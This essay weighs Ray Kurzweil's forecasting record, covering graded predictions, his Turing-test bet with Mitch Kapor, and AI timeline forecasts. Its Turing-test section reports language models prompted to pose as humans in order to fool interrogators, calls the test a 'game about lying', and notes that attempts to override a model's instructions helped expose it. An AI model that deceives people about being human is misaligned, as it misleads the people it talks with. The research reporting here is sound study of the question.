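Kurzweil graded his own predictions first. IEEE Spectrum's *Ray Kurzweil's Slippery Futurism* reports that in January 2010 he told a critic that the book made 108 predictions for 2009 and that all but six were entirely or "essentially" correct. He used "essentially correct" for things he expected to come true within a few years. By October he had a list of 147 predictions for 2009, of which *How My Predictions Are Faring* (Kurzweil, 2010) marks 115 entirely correct, 12 essentially correct, 17 partially correct and three wrong.

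In *Assessing Kurzweil* (2013), Stuart Armstrong, a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, reports how volunteers graded the predictions for 2009, this time divided into 172 statements, as true, weakly true, cannot decide, weakly false or false. Armstrong recruited nine of the volunteers himself, and a second group took part through the volunteering site Youtopia. In 2020 he repeated the exercise with 105 statements about 2019, and 34 volunteers supplied 3,078 grades. Slashdot's *How Accurate Were Ray Kurzweil's Predictions for 2019?* gives the results.

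| Year predicted | Graders | Statements | True or nearly | False or nearly | In between |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2009 | Kurzweil, January 2010 | 108 | 94% | 3% | 3% |
| 2009 | Kurzweil, October 2010 | 147 | 86% | 2% | 12% |
| 2009 | Armstrong's nine volunteers | 172 | 42% | 46% | 12% |
| 2009 | Youtopia volunteers | 172 | 30% | 57% | 13% |
| 2019 | Armstrong's 34 volunteers | 105 | 24% | 67% | 10% |

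Armstrong calls Kurzweil an acceptable forecaster "with very poor self-assessment". Kurzweil isn't unusual in this. In *more on technological forecasting accuracy*, a futurist graded his own forecasts from the 1990s and found 66% correct and another 22% essentially correct, almost the same total as Kurzweil gave himself.

The share of Kurzweil's predictions graded true nearly halved between those for 2009 and those for 2019, when the forecasting period doubled from ten years to twenty. This drop matters more than the gap between Kurzweil's own assessment and his graders', because Armstrong used the same scale both times.

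### True on one reading, false on another

Kurzweil predicted that by 2009 personal computers would be "commonly embedded in clothing and jewelry", and he marks this correct. He reasons that phones and music players are computers, and people carried them in shirt pockets or clipped them to their sleeves. One of his examples is a travel jacket with 18 pockets. A reader who takes "embedded" to mean built into the garment would mark the prediction false, since hardly anyone owned clothes with built-in computers.

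He also predicted that three-dimensional chips would be in common use. In January 2010 he defended this by saying that "many if not most" semiconductors were already three-dimensional. By October he claimed this only for most image sensors and tiny mechanical devices, and cited a forecast that chips with vertical connections would make up 6% of the market by 2015. He was right if "common" means that such chips were on sale in large numbers, but several years early if it means that a typical computer contained one.

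John Rennie, a former editor of *Scientific American*, accuses Kurzweil of slippery futurism in the IEEE Spectrum article. His best example is a 2005 talk in which Kurzweil said that "by 2010 computers will disappear" into clothing and the surroundings. Rennie argues that this was false if taken literally and predicted almost nothing if smartphones count as computers that have disappeared. The BlackBerry phone had been on sale since 2002, so on that looser reading the prediction was already true when Kurzweil made it.

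The charge of vague wording doesn't fit every prediction. In the 1980s Kurzweil wrote that a computer would defeat the world chess champion by 1998, and one did in 1997. His complaint about critics who pick out a few failures is fair, but it doesn't apply to Armstrong's assessment, in which volunteers graded the whole list.

How graders divide the text also affects the score. Kurzweil wrote that intelligent roads would be in use for long-distance travel in 2009, though local roads would still be mostly conventional. A volunteer who commented on *Assessing Kurzweil* marked the first half false and the second half true, giving Kurzweil one success out of two for a forecast that had failed. Grading whole passages is harsher, because a passage with three independent claims, each with a 60% chance of being right, has only a 22% chance of being entirely right.

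None of these percentages has a natural baseline. The statement "China has also emerged as a powerful economic player" counts as much as the chess prediction, and many of the statements depend on one another. Armstrong thinks even 30% is far better than chance, which seems right for predictions this specific, but nobody asked other experts in 1999 to make a matching list for comparison.

### Better on software than on bodies

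Kurzweil did best on computing and communications. He foresaw portable computers, wireless access and a worldwide network that ordinary people would use, although Rennie points out that millions of French households were already booking train tickets through the Minitel system in the 1980s. Some of his software predictions came true late. Another commenter on *Assessing Kurzweil* noted in 2020 that speech recognition and live translation had only recently reached the level he predicted for 2019.

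His hardware predictions were more mixed. He expected a supercomputer that could perform 20 quadrillion operations per second by 2009. IBM announced that one would begin operating in 2012, so Kurzweil considers his prediction a few years off, while a critic called it "wildly, laughably wrong". Both have a point, because supercomputers improve so quickly that a prediction only a few years early can greatly overstate performance. The fastest computer in the world in late 2010 was still nearly eight times slower than he had predicted for 2009.

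Kurzweil's predictions about nanotechnology fared worse. He was right that it would not yet be practical in 2009, but he expected circuits made of carbon nanotubes to be widespread by 2019, and chips are still made of silicon.

Kurzweil has pushed back his forecast for life expectancy by 18 years. In his 2001 essay, he wrote that it was rising by almost half a year every year and that "we will be adding more than a year every year within ten years". In 2026, according to La Nación's *Es científico, trabajó en Google y predice que en 2029 los humanos*, he put the current gain lower, at about four months a year, and expected it to reach a full year by 2029. American life expectancy at birth has risen by only about two years since 2000.

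Kurzweil's clearest failures were predictions about daily life. The 2019 graders agreed unanimously on only five statements, all about virtual reality, and marked them all false. Kurzweil had expected phone calls with three-dimensional images so convincing that people couldn't tell whether the caller was in the room, and an equally convincing sense of touch. He also expected faster computers to bring continued economic expansion up to 2009, but that was a year of severe recession. The New Atlantis singled out that prediction when it discussed a review in *Forbes* that found most of the 2009 list wrong.

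The predictions for 2019 with the best average grades were about problems that would persist. Kurzweil wrote that there would still be a human underclass, and that privacy would remain a political issue despite strong encryption. These are sensible forecasts, but they don't depend on the law of accelerating returns.

### The bet with Mitch Kapor

Kurzweil's most important unexpired prediction is human-level AI by 2029. He and Kapor bet $20,000 on it in 2002, with the money going to a charity of the winner's choice. *A wager on the Turing test* (Kurzweil, 2002) sets out the rules, which avoid many of the ambiguities in his other predictions.

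A committee of three, one from each side and one neutral, appoints three judges and three human foils whom the judges don't know. Each judge then interviews the four candidates (the foils and the computer) by text for two hours each, for a total of 24 hours per trial. The candidates may invent life stories, and the judges may not use AI.

The computer has to pass two tests. At least two of the three judges must decide that it is human. The judges also rank the four candidates from least to most human, and the computer's median rank must equal or beat that of at least two of the three foils.

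The ranking test is harder than it looks. Even if the computer imitated people so well that the judges could only rank the candidates at random, it would fail the test in 44% of trials, as would a real person in its place. A full session has at least three trials, but the published rules don't specify how many the computer has to pass. With three trials, the perfect imitator would have a 92% chance of passing at least once, 59% of passing at least twice, and 18% of passing every time. The committee will have to set the required number of passes before the final session in 2029.

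### The tests that language models have passed

In *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, Jones and Bergen (2025) ran 1,023 much shorter games. An interrogator chatted with a person and a machine at the same time for five minutes, then picked the one that seemed human. Interrogators picked OpenAI's GPT-4.5 over the person in 73% of its games when it was instructed to play an introverted young person who uses slang, and in 36% without those instructions. They picked ELIZA, a simple chatbot from the 1960s, in 23% of its games.

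The study has since appeared in *PNAS*. Rao (2026), in *AI has passed the Turing test*, quotes Jones calling the test a "game about lying for the models", which is a good reason not to treat a pass as proof of general intelligence.

Kapor's judges would be much harder to fool. They get two hours with each candidate, about 48 times as long as Jones and Bergen's interrogators, who were students and paid online participants. Those interrogators made small talk in 61% of games and tested knowledge or reasoning in only 12%. The most effective methods were saying something bizarre and trying to override the machine's instructions, and well-prepared judges would probably use both.

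More time seems to help interrogators, but the evidence is limited. Jones and Bergen repeated the experiment with 15-minute games, using GPT-5 because OpenAI had withdrawn GPT-4.5. *A Rigorous Turing Test* (Temtsin, Kaber and colleagues, 2025) reports that GPT-5 won 59% of its games. Temtsin and colleagues removed the time limit, and GPT-4-Turbo fooled only one interrogator in 37 games. Both comparisons changed the model as well as the time, and GPT-4-Turbo is now several generations old, so they can't show how a current model would do over two hours.

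The popular five-minute limit for the Turing test comes from Alan Turing's 1950 forecast that, around the year 2000, an average interrogator would have no more than a 70% chance of identifying the machine after five minutes. *Who are you?* (2026) points out that he didn't intend this forecast as the criterion for passing.

In 2014 the organisers of a short Turing test announced that Eugene Goostman, a chatbot posing as a 13-year-old Ukrainian boy, had passed. According to *How hard should the Turing test be?* (2014), Kurzweil rejected the claim and expected a long period of similarly dubious ones.

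### Is 2029 still an unusual forecast?

In 1999, when Kurzweil first predicted human-level AI for 2029, many experts thought it was a century away or impossible. His date now falls within the range of ordinary forecasts, though forecasters are often predicting different things.

In September 2025, 524 people on the forecasting site Metaculus gave an 85% chance that an AI would pass the Kapor test before 2030 (*Before 2030, will an AI complete the Turing Test*, 2020). A July 2026 list of Metaculus questions gives later dates for "general" AI, which must also handle physical objects. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, June 2026) uses a stricter definition and reports dates around the middle of the century. Superforecasters are people with an exceptional record in forecasting tournaments.

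| Target | Forecasters | Median date |
|---|---|---|
| A long, adversarial Turing test against well-informed judges | Metaculus, September 2025 | April 2029 |
| "Weakly general" AI: one system that passes a Turing test, does well in a school maths exam and learns a video game | Metaculus, July 2026 | August 2028 |
| "General" AI: a two-hour Turing test, expert-level exams and programming, and assembling a model car | Metaculus, July 2026 | October 2032 |
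| Better than nine out of ten professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation | Superforecasters, 2026 | 2047, if before 2100 |
| The same | Experts, 2026 | 2050, if before 2100 |

Most of the 20-year spread probably arises because the forecasts have different targets. A machine could hold a convincing two-hour conversation without being able to run a company's accounts for a year. The Forecasting Research Institute has also said that recent test results suggest its median expert is substantially underestimating progress.

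The AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI development, looks at a narrower milestone, an AI that could replace all the programmers at an AI company. In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (April 2026) estimate that the length of the tasks AI can complete doubles every four to four and a half months. In March 2026, METR measured one model as succeeding half the time on tasks that take a person at least 16 hours. If the length kept doubling at that pace from 16 hours, it would reach a person's working year in the second half of 2028. That is a long extrapolation from software tasks, and METR considers its measurements above 16 hours unreliable.

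The strongest current systems are superhuman at some tasks and unreliable at others. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, September 2026) reports that Astra scored 62.7% on a set of unfamiliar interactive puzzles, all of which people can solve, and 99.9% with memory-management features that OpenAI designed. The best system in March had scored less than 1%. Yet people had to intervene in more than half of the cases where OpenAI's agents succeeded at research tasks lasting four to eight hours, according to *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (Help Net Security, September 2026).

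### What would count as success

Kurzweil made two claims about 2029, and one could be true without the other. The first is that a computer will pass the Turing test. The second, in the 2005 wording that AI Impacts quotes, is that passing will indicate "intelligence indistinguishable from that of biological humans". Judging the prediction fairly means checking the second claim separately, by asking whether AI can do nearly all desk work as well as skilled people, without anyone correcting it.

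| By the end of 2029 | The bet | Human-level AI by 2029 |
|---|---|---|
| AI passes the test and can do nearly all desk work | Kurzweil wins | Right |
| AI passes the test but still needs supervision in most jobs | Kurzweil wins | Wrong, because the test measured less than he thought |
| AI can do nearly all desk work, but none passes the test | Kapor wins | Right in substance |
| Neither happens | Kapor wins | Wrong |

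The third outcome is plausible because AI companies sell assistants that admit to being machines. Someone would have to prepare a model specially to deceive the judges.

In his 2010 assessment, Kurzweil imagines a near miss in which a computer fails the Turing test in 2029 and passes in 2033. He writes that Kapor would win the money, but that his own vision would still be "essentially correct". He has a point, since four years is a small error in a forecast made thirty years ahead. It would still be a miss for anyone who relied on the date, and Kurzweil himself says that most inventions fail because of bad timing.

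### Salvation just in time

Some critics suspect that Kurzweil's dates reflect his hopes. The writer Kevin Kelly claims that people generally expect the technology that will save them to arrive just within their own lifetimes. He named this the Maes–Garreau law, after the computer scientist Pattie Maes and the journalist Joel Garreau. Maes had noticed that colleagues who hoped to upload their minds into computers expected the technology to arrive around the time they turned 70.

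Armstrong and Sotala tested the claim in 2012 on 95 dated predictions of human-level AI and found little support for it. The dates didn't cluster near the end of the forecasters' expected lives. Instead, more than a third of the forecasters expected AI in roughly 15 to 25 years, whatever their age. This is a different bias, and perhaps a more practical one, because a date about 20 years away is soon enough to be exciting but too distant to be checked soon.

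Kurzweil's AI predictions don't fit the law well. He was born in 1948, so he would be 81 in 2029 but 97 in 2045, an age few men reach. He has also kept the 2029 date since he was 51, so it is now much less than the usual twenty years away.

His medical forecasts fit the wishful-thinking explanation better. The date when medicine starts adding a year of life for every year that passes has moved from 2011, when he was 63, to 2029 or the early 2030s, when he will be in his eighties. It has stayed in his near future while the evidence for it has hardly improved. That makes the explanation reasonable, but a single case can't confirm it, and the forecast could still be right even if hope influenced it.

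### From 2029 to 2045

No single correction fits all of Kurzweil's predictions, because AI seems to be running close to his schedule while some of the failed predictions, such as nanotube chips, may never come true. If he were always about ten years early, the Singularity would move to 2055. If everything took twice as long as he expects, counting from the 1999 book, it would move to 2091. Grading the 2019 predictions again in 2029 would help to show which correction is closer. If most had come true by then, a ten-year delay would look plausible.

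Kurzweil's record in each field is a better guide to his remaining predictions than his average score. The forecast for 2029 is mainly about software, where he has done well. The merger he expects by 2045 requires nanobots in the brain and much faster medical progress than today's, and he has done worst in those fields. He also made that forecast forty years ahead, and his accuracy fell sharply between his ten-year and twenty-year predictions.

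Human-level AI by 2029 would therefore add only modestly to the case for Kurzweil's merger in 2045. Suppose someone gives the merger a 10% chance of arriving on time. They put the chance of human-level AI by 2029 at 80% if the merger is on schedule and 40% if it isn't, since many people who doubt the merger also expect AI soon. Success in 2029 would raise the 10% to about 18%, while failure would lower it to less than 4%. The numbers are only illustrative, but the imbalance is real because the merger requires human-level AI, which could arrive without the merger.
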